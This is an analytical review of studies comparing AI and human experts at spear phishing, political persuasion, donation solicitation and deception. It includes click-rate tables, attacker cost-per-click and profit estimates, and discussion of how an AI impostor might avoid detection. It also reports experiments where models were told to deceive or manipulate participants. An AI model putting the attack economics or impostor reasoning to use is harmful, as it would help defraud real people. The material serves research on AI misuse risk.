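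The study was designed to detect large effects, and it was big enough to show that both kinds of spear phishing beat a generic scam. It was much too small to show that AI and experts are equally good. Hoxhunt's finding of near-parity in late 2024 is reassuring, but the study's result is so uncertain that it would have been consistent with almost any finding.

The 12% in this study is the click rate for a generic scam email that the researchers adapted from spam in their own inboxes. People often misread it as the human score, which would make AI four and a half times as effective as a person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, described AI as "350% better than the control group", which is easy to mistake for a comparison with experts.

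The tie also depended on how the researchers set up the human side. They wrote one email about research opportunities for all 24 people in the expert group, while AI wrote a different one for each person. About 40% of people in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. An expert who tailored each email might have beaten AI, though at much greater expense.

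On the other hand, the experts may have benefited from a formatting error that turned a large block of text into one long link in 11 of their 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The researchers suggest that the bigger link may have caught people's attention, or that the mistake made the email seem more human, but they acknowledge that the difference could be due to chance. If the error did help, AI might have won without it.

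The AI's score also depended partly on human expertise. The researchers put a lot of work into its instructions, which included the V-Triad and other established principles of persuasion, so the experts were competing against a system they had taught to use their own methods.

Human help added little once AI had those instructions. When researchers could correct AI's work, they edited the text of 48% of the emails, usually by changing a word or two, and the click rate was 56%, compared with 54% without their help. In 2023, human guidance had raised GPT-4's click rate from 30% to 43% across all participants. These results are consistent with a decline in the value of a human partner, like the one in chess, but the groups are too small to be sure.

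The researchers also rated the later AI emails more highly. They would have left 71% of them unchanged, compared with 25% in 2023. But the 2023 figures are all multiples of 25%, which suggests they may have rated as few as four emails.

As in Hoxhunt's series, the human score fell while AI caught up. AI's click rate rose from 30% to 54% across all participants, and the experts' fell from 69% to 54%. On the log odds scale, AI's improvement accounts for about 60% of the change in the gap, and the experts' decline accounts for the rest. That decline is weak evidence about human skill, because a free gift card and a research opportunity appeal to people for different reasons, and the 2023 figures include clicks on the second copy of the email.

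In both groups' later rounds, AI tailored its emails to individuals, while the experts' emails were, or seem to have been, written for a wide audience. This is a realistic comparison for bulk phishing, but it doesn't show whether AI can beat the best email an expert can write for a particular organisation, and in one large field trial a human expert still won.

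## Why did a human expert still win a large phishing field trial?

A human clearly beat AI in the largest test of individually tailored phishing emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Emails written by one security researcher got 24.2% of targets to click, compared with about 10% for AI-written emails, though the AI's cost per click was about 80 times lower. The AI models were small, which probably explains part of the gap in click rates. But this was also the only trial so far in which a human wrote a separate email for every target.

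### How the Braunschweig trial worked

The researchers gathered staff addresses much as an attacker would and searched the web for each one. They found information about 4,010 people. They found nothing to tailor an email with for the other 3,731, so they split them at random between two generic emails. From the 4,010, they randomly picked 100 people to get emails by the human author and 600 to get the generic emails. The remaining 3,310 each got an email that AI had written for them.

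The human author was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each target. The 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes. The human and the AI had the same information and fictitious senders, so they wrote about similar topics, such as conferences and research collaborations. The researchers adapted one of the generic emails, a fake password reset, from the university's earlier phishing training. They chose the other, an invitation to a staff survey, from three drafts by GPT-4o.

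| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by the human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for AI, which is its 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. They base the other click rates on emails delivered, and the same method would give AI 10.4%.

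The comparison between the human and AI is fair because recipients were randomly assigned to get one kind of tailored email or the other. The log odds ratio for AI relative to the human is −1.02 (95% confidence interval −1.49 to −0.54). The human sent few emails, so the true click rate for those emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above AI's rate.

### How much did tailoring help?

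Czybik and colleagues report that AI's tailored emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, but the study didn't assign people to the two groups at random. About 85% of the people who received a generic email had no information about them online, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Some of their accounts were probably no longer in use, since 17% of the emails to them never arrived, compared with 4% of AI's tailored emails.

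A fairer comparison for AI's targets is the 600 people whom the researchers picked at random from the same pool. Generic emails reached 547 of them, and 32 clicked (5.9%). Compared with that group, AI's tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is still too large an effect to put down to chance. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, gives the factor as 2.4 in its announcement *AI Goes Phishing*, but in the paper that number is the human's lead over AI.

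The human won because of tailored emails and had no clear advantage with generic ones (log odds ratio −0.10, interval −0.43 to +0.24). Among people with public information, tailoring raised the click rate on the human's emails fivefold, from 4.9% to 24.2%, but on the AI's only from 6.8% to 10.4%. The fivefold figure probably overstates the human's gain from tailoring, because staff may have recognised the human's generic email, a password reset, from earlier training.

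### Why did more information not help AI?

The researchers divided the AI's targets into three groups by the length of the profile it had compiled on each person. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for people with the longest. The researchers had expected longer profiles to produce more convincing emails.

Czybik and colleagues think AI handled long profiles badly. With only a few facts, it repeated them closely in a short, specific email, but with many, it paraphrased, left out details and drifted away from what the person actually did. As evidence, they measured the overlap in words between sources, profiles and emails. The longest profiles did have fewer words in common with their sources. But the proportion of a profile's words that reached the email barely varied, at 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the others.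 That difference seems too small to have halved the click rate.

The targets may be part of the explanation. People with long profiles are often established academics, who may get so many invitations from strangers that they ignore nearly all of them. They clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues did (10 of 183), so they don't seem to have been more careful in general. The human expert's results for people with long profiles would help settle this, but the paper gives only one overall rate for the human's targets.

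AI's weaker results with the longest profiles explain little of the human's lead. If AI had done as well with those profiles as with the others, its overall click rate would have been about 12.4%, still only half the human's. With just two minutes to write, the human may have picked one or two relevant facts and built the email around them, which AI failed to do when it had a lot of material.

### How strong were the two sides?

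The trial didn't use the best AI available. The researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, because of the university's privacy requirements and because a careful attacker might avoid commercial services. The largest model they used for the tailored emails had 14 billion parameters. The models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and the researchers considered poor profiles the emails' main weakness. In a small side test with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

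Other evidence suggests that stronger models are better at researching targets. In the later study by Heiding and colleagues, software built on GPT-4o found correct and sufficient information about 88% of targets and confused 4% with somebody else. The task was easier because the targets had stated their university and field when they signed up.

The human also had only seven minutes for research and writing, which took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes by hand. Czybik and colleagues call the human's result an upper bound on what better AI models could achieve, but a better model, or a human with more time, could exceed it.

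Results from a single author are also weak evidence about human experts in general. Another expert might have got 15% or 35% of targets to click, and the confidence interval doesn't include that uncertainty. This author may have had an advantage at a university, since a senior academic knows what a believable conference invitation looks like. They might have done worse against a shipping company's staff.

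A week before the first phishing emails, the university also told staff about the exercise and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who got no such warning clicked more often, so the click rates are probably lower than a real attacker would see. But both sides' targets got the warning, so it doesn't explain why the human won.

### Two other large trials

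AI and a human performed almost equally well in a phishing trial at a large US public university. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested 9,129 staff with lateral phishing, in which the email seems to come from inside the organisation. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions: a supervisor's request about professional development, an offer of glasses for a solar eclipse, and a job offer.

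| Email | AI click rate | Human click rate | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.3% | 21.7% | −0.02 |
| Eclipse glasses | 10.3% | 6.7% | +0.48 |
| Job offer | 4.8% | 4.5% | +0.08 |
| All | 12.2% | 10.9% | +0.12 |

Nearly all of AI's lead came from the eclipse email. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Data entry on the linked page is a better measure than clicks. AI got 5.4% of recipients to enter data and the human got 4.8%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The log odds ratio (+0.13) is almost the same as for clicks.

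The design made a close result likely. The researchers adjusted the human's emails to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. That is a good way to compare wording, but it removes most of the decisions an expert might make better. Much of the persuasion also came from the internal address. The 34 people who entered data and then answered a questionnaire rated their agreement that the address had influenced them at 4.77 out of 5 on average. The human was also a communications professional, who writes well but isn't necessarily good at deceiving people.

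*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional, QR-code and AI-written phishing among 36,699 participants at three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, click rates passed 30%, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes did better than conventional ones. But no human expert wrote tailored emails for the study, so it can't show how AI compares with an expert.

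### All the email comparisons on one scale

The table puts the Braunschweig and US university results beside the contests run by IBM, Hoxhunt and Heiding's academic team. The last column includes a 95% confidence interval where the group sizes are known.

| Trial | AI | Human writer | Human time per recipient | Who tailored emails to individuals? | Recipients | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
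| Academic contest, 2023 | GPT-4 | Phishing researchers | About 5 minutes (estimate) | Neither | About 56 | −1.6 (−2.8 to −0.5) |
| IBM, 2023 | ChatGPT | Red team | About 1 minute | Neither | Over 1,600 | −0.28 (−0.57 to +0.02) |
| Hoxhunt, March 2023 | ChatGPT | Red team | Seconds at most | Neither | 53,127 | −0.38 |
| US university | GPT-4 | Communications professional | Not stated | Neither | 9,129 | +0.12 (−0.01 to +0.25) |
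| Academic contest, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phishing researchers | Not stated | AI | About 50 | −0.02 (−1.1 to +1.1) |
| Hoxhunt, November 2024 | Hoxhunt's agent | Red team | Not stated | AI | 70,000 for AI | −0.09 |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Hoxhunt's agent | Red team | Not stated | AI | 70,000 for AI | +0.22 |
| Braunschweig, generic | GPT-4o | Adapted training template | Almost none | Neither | 3,653 | −0.10 (−0.43 to +0.24) |
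| Braunschweig, tailored | Small open-weight models | Security researcher | 7 minutes | Both | 3,276 | −1.02 (−1.49 to −0.54) |

Chance explains some of the spread in results. The 2024 academic contest was so small that its tie is compatible with a human lead as big as the one in Braunschweig. But chance can't explain the difference between the result for Braunschweig's tailored emails and the US university's result, because the two log odds ratios differ by 1.14, about four and a half times the standard error of that difference.

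The strength of the AI model alone doesn't explain the results either. GPT-4 lost heavily in the 2023 academic contest and roughly tied at the US university. The small models in Braunschweig were probably no weaker than the ChatGPT of early 2023, yet they lost by much more than ChatGPT did in IBM's and Hoxhunt's tests. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap in Braunschweig, but it's unclear by how much, because no trial has tested emails by small and large models on the same group of people.

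Professional experience doesn't predict the winner well. A university researcher beat AI by a wide margin, while Hoxhunt's red team lost to it in 2025. Against novices, AI may have been ahead from early on. In a Brigham Young University study that began around 2023, cybersecurity students sent scam messages based on each recipient's personal details. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reports that GPT-4's messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, a log odds ratio of +0.38. But the recipients were volunteers who rated how convincing the messages were, so the study isn't comparable with a test on unsuspecting staff.

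Human effort per recipient is the explanation that best fits the results. Humans won by a wide margin in the two comparisons where they spent at least five minutes per recipient. IBM's red team put in more hours than the Braunschweig author but spread them over about 800 recipients and won narrowly. When the AI tailored its emails and the humans did not, the results ranged from near-parity to a modest AI lead.

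The trials are few and differ in many ways, so what looks like an effect of human effort could be due to something else, such as a better choice of topic. Still, the most plausible explanation is that by 2025 AI had caught up with experts at writing for many people, but small models were still well behind an expert who thought about each target.

AI would have needed to gain about 1.0 on the log odds scale to match the human expert in Braunschweig. Its click rate rose by about that much between the two academic contests, although the offer in the email also changed, so a gap of this size could close quickly. A leading model may already have closed it, but nobody has published a trial in which a leading 2026 model and a human expert both tailor every email.

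### What does a click cost?

The Braunschweig author spent seven minutes on each email, which costs about $5.83 at $50 an hour. With a click rate of 24.2%, that comes to $24 per click. AI took about 45 seconds of computing time per email, and Czybik and colleagues put the total cost, including web searches, at about $0.03. At 10 clicks per 100 emails sent, each click cost $0.30.

This 80-to-1 ratio leaves out the cost of building the system and assumes that nobody checks the emails. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Two of its figures come from Heiding and colleagues, who estimated that their own tool cost $16,120 to develop and found that checking an AI email took about a minute even when it needed no changes.

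| Assumption | Human cost per click | AI cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Human paid $50 an hour, AI system already built | $24 | $0.30 |
| Human spends a minute checking each AI email | $24 | $8.70 |
| AI system costs $16,120 and sends only 3,310 emails | $24 | $49 |
| Human paid $2.25 an hour, the global average wage | $1.08 | $0.30 |

AI is therefore cheaper unless the attacker has to build an expensive system for a single campaign. If the human is paid $50 an hour, a $16,120 system would break even after about 6,800 emails. A criminal who buys or copies an existing tool would break even much sooner.

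Cost per click is the right measure when an attacker has plenty of targets and can get more clicks by sending more emails, but not when the list is short. In Braunschweig, replacing an AI email with a human one would cost an extra $5.80 and raise the chance of a click by about 14 percentage points. Each additional click would therefore cost about $41, which is little to pay for access to a valuable account.

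### Is AI phishing 50 times more profitable?

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large campaigns. In their profit model, they valued a successful attack at $136 and took conversion rates (the chance that a click leads to a payment) from legitimate marketing.

The ratio is unstable because the human expert barely makes a profit in this model. If the expert's time is valued at the global average wage, AI earns about 36 times as much per hour at the highest conversion rate and about 80 times as much at the median rate. At the lowest rate, the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless. If the expert's time is valued at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the expert loses money at all three conversion rates.

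The model also assumes that the expert spends 30 minutes on each recipient's email, but the expert's 54% click rate came from a single email sent to all 24 people in the group. If the expert spent 30 minutes in total, the profit at the median conversion rate would be about $80 an hour, close to AI's $98. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that a shared email probably wouldn't work as well on a larger, more varied group, so AI's true advantage is likely to be between the model's estimate and this one.

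Their estimate of when the tool pays off also looks too low. They say AI is more profitable than an expert for groups of around 5,000 people. But by their own hourly figures, AI's advantage is only about $1.04 per email at the global average wage, so it would take roughly 15,500 targets to recover the $16,120. At US wages, it would take about 1,000.

The Braunschweig results give a better comparison because the human actually spent seven minutes on each target. With a payment of $136 and the median conversion rate, a click is worth about $3.20. At $50 an hour, a human-written email would cost $5.83 and bring in 78 cents on average, while an AI-written email would cost 3 cents and bring in 32 cents. Even at the highest conversion rate, the human-written email would bring in only $2.60. At this wage, AI turns tailored phishing from a loss into a profit, a change that can't be expressed as a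 single multiple.

Cheap skilled labour would change the result. If a fraud operation could hire someone this good for $2.25 an hour, it would make about 51 cents in profit on each human email and 29 cents on each AI email. It would then earn more by having people write to as many targets as their working hours allowed and using AI for the rest. Probably few people with this skill would work for so little, but wages in some fraud operations are low enough to delay the cost crossover.

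### Which crossover came first?

In email phishing, AI became cheaper than skilled humans before it became more effective. It probably already cost less per click by 2023, when IBM's red team narrowly beat ChatGPT. At $50 an hour, the red team's 16 hours cost about $7 per click, and the five minutes spent on the ChatGPT email cost about 5 cents per click. AI didn't pull ahead on click rate in Hoxhunt's contests until March 2025. The difference in cost mattered less for mass emails, though, because an attacker can send one good human-written email to any number of people.

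The point at which AI becomes cheaper than a human matters much more for individually tailored emails, because a human has to start again with every target. AI had clearly passed that point by the time of the Braunschweig trial, at least for attackers who could reuse a system and had thousands of targets. But AI had not caught up with humans on click rate, and no published trial has yet shown it beating an expert who tailors each email.

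## Is AI already more persuasive than expert humans?

In text conversations about politics and charity, AI has been more persuasive than every group of human experts researchers have tested it against. That is a stronger result than in phishing. But most of these experiments tested open argument rather than deception, and AI's lead seems to come largely from writing far more, far faster, than a person can, which would look odd if the AI were posing as a human colleague.

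### From parity to a lead over lay people

Early studies mostly compared AI with ordinary people and found little difference. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that AI's messages on subjects such as an assault weapons ban changed opinions about as much as lay people's did. The researchers noted that political consultants or professional campaigners might still do better. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total and found an average difference between AI and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. But results varied widely, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old.

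The first signs of an AI lead came from live conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% greater odds of getting higher agreement than a human without them, a log odds ratio of +0.59 (95% confidence interval +0.23 to +0.96). Without the details, GPT-4's log odds ratio was only +0.20, which could easily be chance. Human debaters got no clear benefit from the details.

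The difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally concluded that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception directly. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader chatted with them and pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding.

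When Claude tried to persuade quiz takers to choose a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders (a log odds ratio of +0.43). Those rates include people who would have got the question wrong anyway. Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Human deceivers reduced that to 62.4% and Claude to 55.1%, so Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about twice as much.

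Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question by about one point per question, which would leave it about four points ahead on the tenth. The decline was clear only on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false claims, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human persuader's false claim made almost no difference. A long fraud requires the victim to believe a series of lies, so losing credibility this quickly would put an AI at a disadvantage.

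The human opponents were not very strong. They came from an online survey site and wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a smaller lead in deception (34.7% against 28.2%) and no clear lead overall, although it reused the human results from the first experiment.

### Tests against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested AI against much better opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data.

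In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The ten positions covered subjects such as immigration, the monarchy and assisted suicide. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

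The researchers worked hard to find and motivate good persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions and got about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The best performer in each group except the random lay people won £1,000.

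| Human persuaders | Notice given | Humans' effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 lay people selected by tournament | 4 days | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 21 days | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters beat random lay people by 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by more than that. The range of human skill in this kind of persuasion therefore looks narrow, which would help explain how AI went from parity with lay people to a clear lead over champions in a few years.

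AI was ahead on all ten issues. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue.

No individual human did better than AI either. The best, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below AI's average in the first two experiments. But each debater held only about 20 conversations per experiment, and the statistical method pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group's average. It is therefore still possible that a rare person matches AI, though there is no sign of one in the data.

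### Did coaching help the humans?

Until the second experiment, none of the human persuaders had received feedback on how persuasive they were, and the tournament players learned only whether they had advanced. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up how AI would have replied at any point.

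After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.5 to +2.5). They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards (2.5 to 5.7).

Eight hours is very little practice compared with the years chess players have spent training with computers. The result shows that experts can't quickly copy what AI does, but leaves open how much they would gain from a year of such feedback.

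### How much of the lead is speed and length?

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to human length and speed, which averaged 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

The models didn't keep to a word limit reliably, so the researchers adjusted their instructions every day. They set the next day's target length to

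(E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. If E was 51 and the AI had averaged 61 words over the first half of the data, the next target would be 41. This matched the overall average but not each message, so AI could still write more in some replies than in others.

With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one (2.8 to 5.5). AI's advantage over the best humans therefore depended on how much text or information it delivered in a given time.

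The chat rules probably made the humans slower than they would be elsewhere. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A fraudster working from a prepared script has neither restriction. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as coached champions, and an attacker could run thousands of copies of it at once.

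### Do more facts explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps because it lets AI fit in more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

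Participants' ratings suggest the same thing. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Cutting AI's claims from 37 to 12 per conversation reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation. If equal proportional cuts in claims always had the same effect, the restricted AI should have beaten the debaters by more than three points, yet the two tied. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or coming across as more human.

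The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims on its own. The restriction changed length and speed together, and a longer reply can contain better explanations and more answers to objections as well as more facts. The 89% comes from averages for a small number of groups, so a few differences between humans and AI can produce a strong correlation.

### Differences between AI models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found less support for the idea that facts persuade. It tested seven models on 19,145 American voters, using immigration and the minimum wage as topics. In half of the AI conversations, the model was instructed to rely on information, which the earlier study of persuasion training had found to be the most effective instruction. Overall, the instruction made no clear difference to how persuasive the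 models were.

The instruction made some models more persuasive and others less. With it, the share of people Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points above the control group, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but the models didn't choose their tactics at random, and their choices may have depended on how the conversation was going.

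Averaged over both kinds of instruction, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The margin of error on each figure is about 2.7 points, so only the gap between Claude and Grok is clear. GPT-5 with plain instructions did as well as Claude with the instructions that worked better for it, so the ranking reflects the instructions as much as the models.

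AI's lead over the expert debaters may be larger than Hackenburg and colleagues measured. They told every model in their opinion experiments, including GPT-5.4, to rely on information. If GPT-5.4 responds to that instruction as GPT-5 did, it could have been more persuasive without it.

Chen and colleagues compared AI chats with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, so their results can't show that AI beats human experts in conversation. The video shifted opinion on immigration by 13.5 points, against an average of 20.3 for AI, but it couldn't answer questions and took much less of a viewer's time than a chat.

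### Does AI also get people to act?

A social engineer needs the target to act, and changing an opinion may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors over seven years.

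AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did, although the June 2026 version of the paper gave the difference as 10.8 pence. Both figures are large relative to a £1 bonus. The canvassers had a strong incentive to try, since they were paid £140 an hour plus prizes. But most canvassers are used to talking to people in person, and in a text chat they can't use their voice or appearance, or benefit from the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face.

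When the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again in September 2026, the effects had faded. In the opinion experiments, typically five to ten months after the conversation, much of the change in opinion had worn off, whether the persuader was AI or human. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. This fading would limit a political campaign far more than a fraudster, who needs the victim to act only once.

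### Why opinions may be a poor guide to actions

An experiment by several of the same researchers gives the best reason to doubt that AI's lead in changing opinions carries over to social engineering. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI encouraged 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website.

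Talking with AI increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. But the versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

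If AI beat the debaters because of the facts it supplied, and facts about an issue do little to make people act, then AI's lead over the debaters is almost no evidence of how well it would do at fraud. The low correlations support this argument only weakly, because with just 15 versions to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The finding about information is more convincing because it appeared in both studies and in participants' own reports of how much they had learned.

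The petition results also suggest that technique matters less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 percentage points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Many victims of social engineering are similarly receptive. An employee who gets what looks like a plausible request from a colleague is usually willing to help and needs only a reason to do it now. If technique makes little difference with such people, skilled humans have less of an advantage over novices, and AI has less scope to outperform skilled humans.

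The petition study had no human persuaders, so the donation experiment is the only one of these that compares AI with experts at getting people to act. AI clearly outperformed the experts, which suggests that its advantage isn't limited to changing opinions. But the experiment didn't include an AI limited to human speed and length, so it isn't clear whether throughput was again responsible. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, which is also information, though more practical than policy arguments.

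Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six that AI hadn't been told to use. This suggests AI did more than recite facts. It could also mean people who had just given more money felt more positive about the whole conversation.

### What an AI impostor would keep

An AI that poses as a human has to write like one. A colleague who answered a casual question with 300 well-organised words in under a second would arouse suspicion. In the contest with the debaters, participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. The restricted AI is therefore more useful to an impostor, but it only tied with human experts.

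Keeping messages short may not hide that an AI wrote them. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and participants still recognised it as AI about three times out of four. But participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards its position, though they may have guessed AI because the arguments were good. Who is speaking makes little difference in a debate, but in a fraud that depends on a false identity, a target who realises that "the finance director" is a chatbot will probably stop cooperating.

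The restriction would matter less in some kinds of attack. The recipient of an email can't see how long it took to write, so AI's speed reduces the attacker's costs without revealing that AI was used. And an AI that pretends to be a company's automated assistant doesn't need to slow down or shorten its answers.

Many pretexts also give the target little to disagree with. In Mouton and colleagues' example of the help-desk worker who gave an old acquaintance the wireless password, the request worked because it seemed friendly and routine. AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who initially disagreed, whereas a good pretext is meant to avoid any disagreement.

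Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Impostors try to exploit that trust by posing as a manager, a bank or a relative. Once a target accepts the identity, the request may succeed regardless of how well the attacker argues. The skill that matters is getting the target to accept the identity, and none of these experiments measured it.

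*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which tries to bypass their reasoning and includes deception. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro discussed health, finance or public policy while pursuing a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

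Gemini changed people's beliefs and behavior, including what they did with money, but the results varied by subject and country. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful, so how often a model uses them is a poor measure of its skill at manipulation. The studies compared Gemini with written information cards, not human manipulators, so they don't show whether AI or humans are more persuasive.

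The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues is the only one here that compares AI with humans at misleading people for money. AI did better, but the humans it competed against were lay people, and participants knew that their partner's advice might be bad. A restricted AI that tied with champion debaters would probably beat most ordinary fraudsters in a text conversation. Whether it would beat a skilled red teamer is much less certain, because debaters and canvassers practise open persuasion, and no published experiment of this kind has included people who deceive others for a living.

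### Evidence from outside experiments

Several writers doubt that these results describe what AI can do in ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that they aren't. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about professionals, counting deception and relationship-building as part of persuasion. It also distinguishes typical professionals from the best human persuaders, such as leading diplomats. By that standard, even a contest with world champion debaters tests AI against only some of the best human persuaders.

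The absence of visible effects is stronger evidence that AI isn't swaying elections than that it isn't helping to commit fraud. A campaign that changed millions of votes would show up in election results and polls, while many fraud victims never find out who or what deceived them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also warns against equating persuasion with deceit, so the absence of one in the real world is weak evidence about the other.

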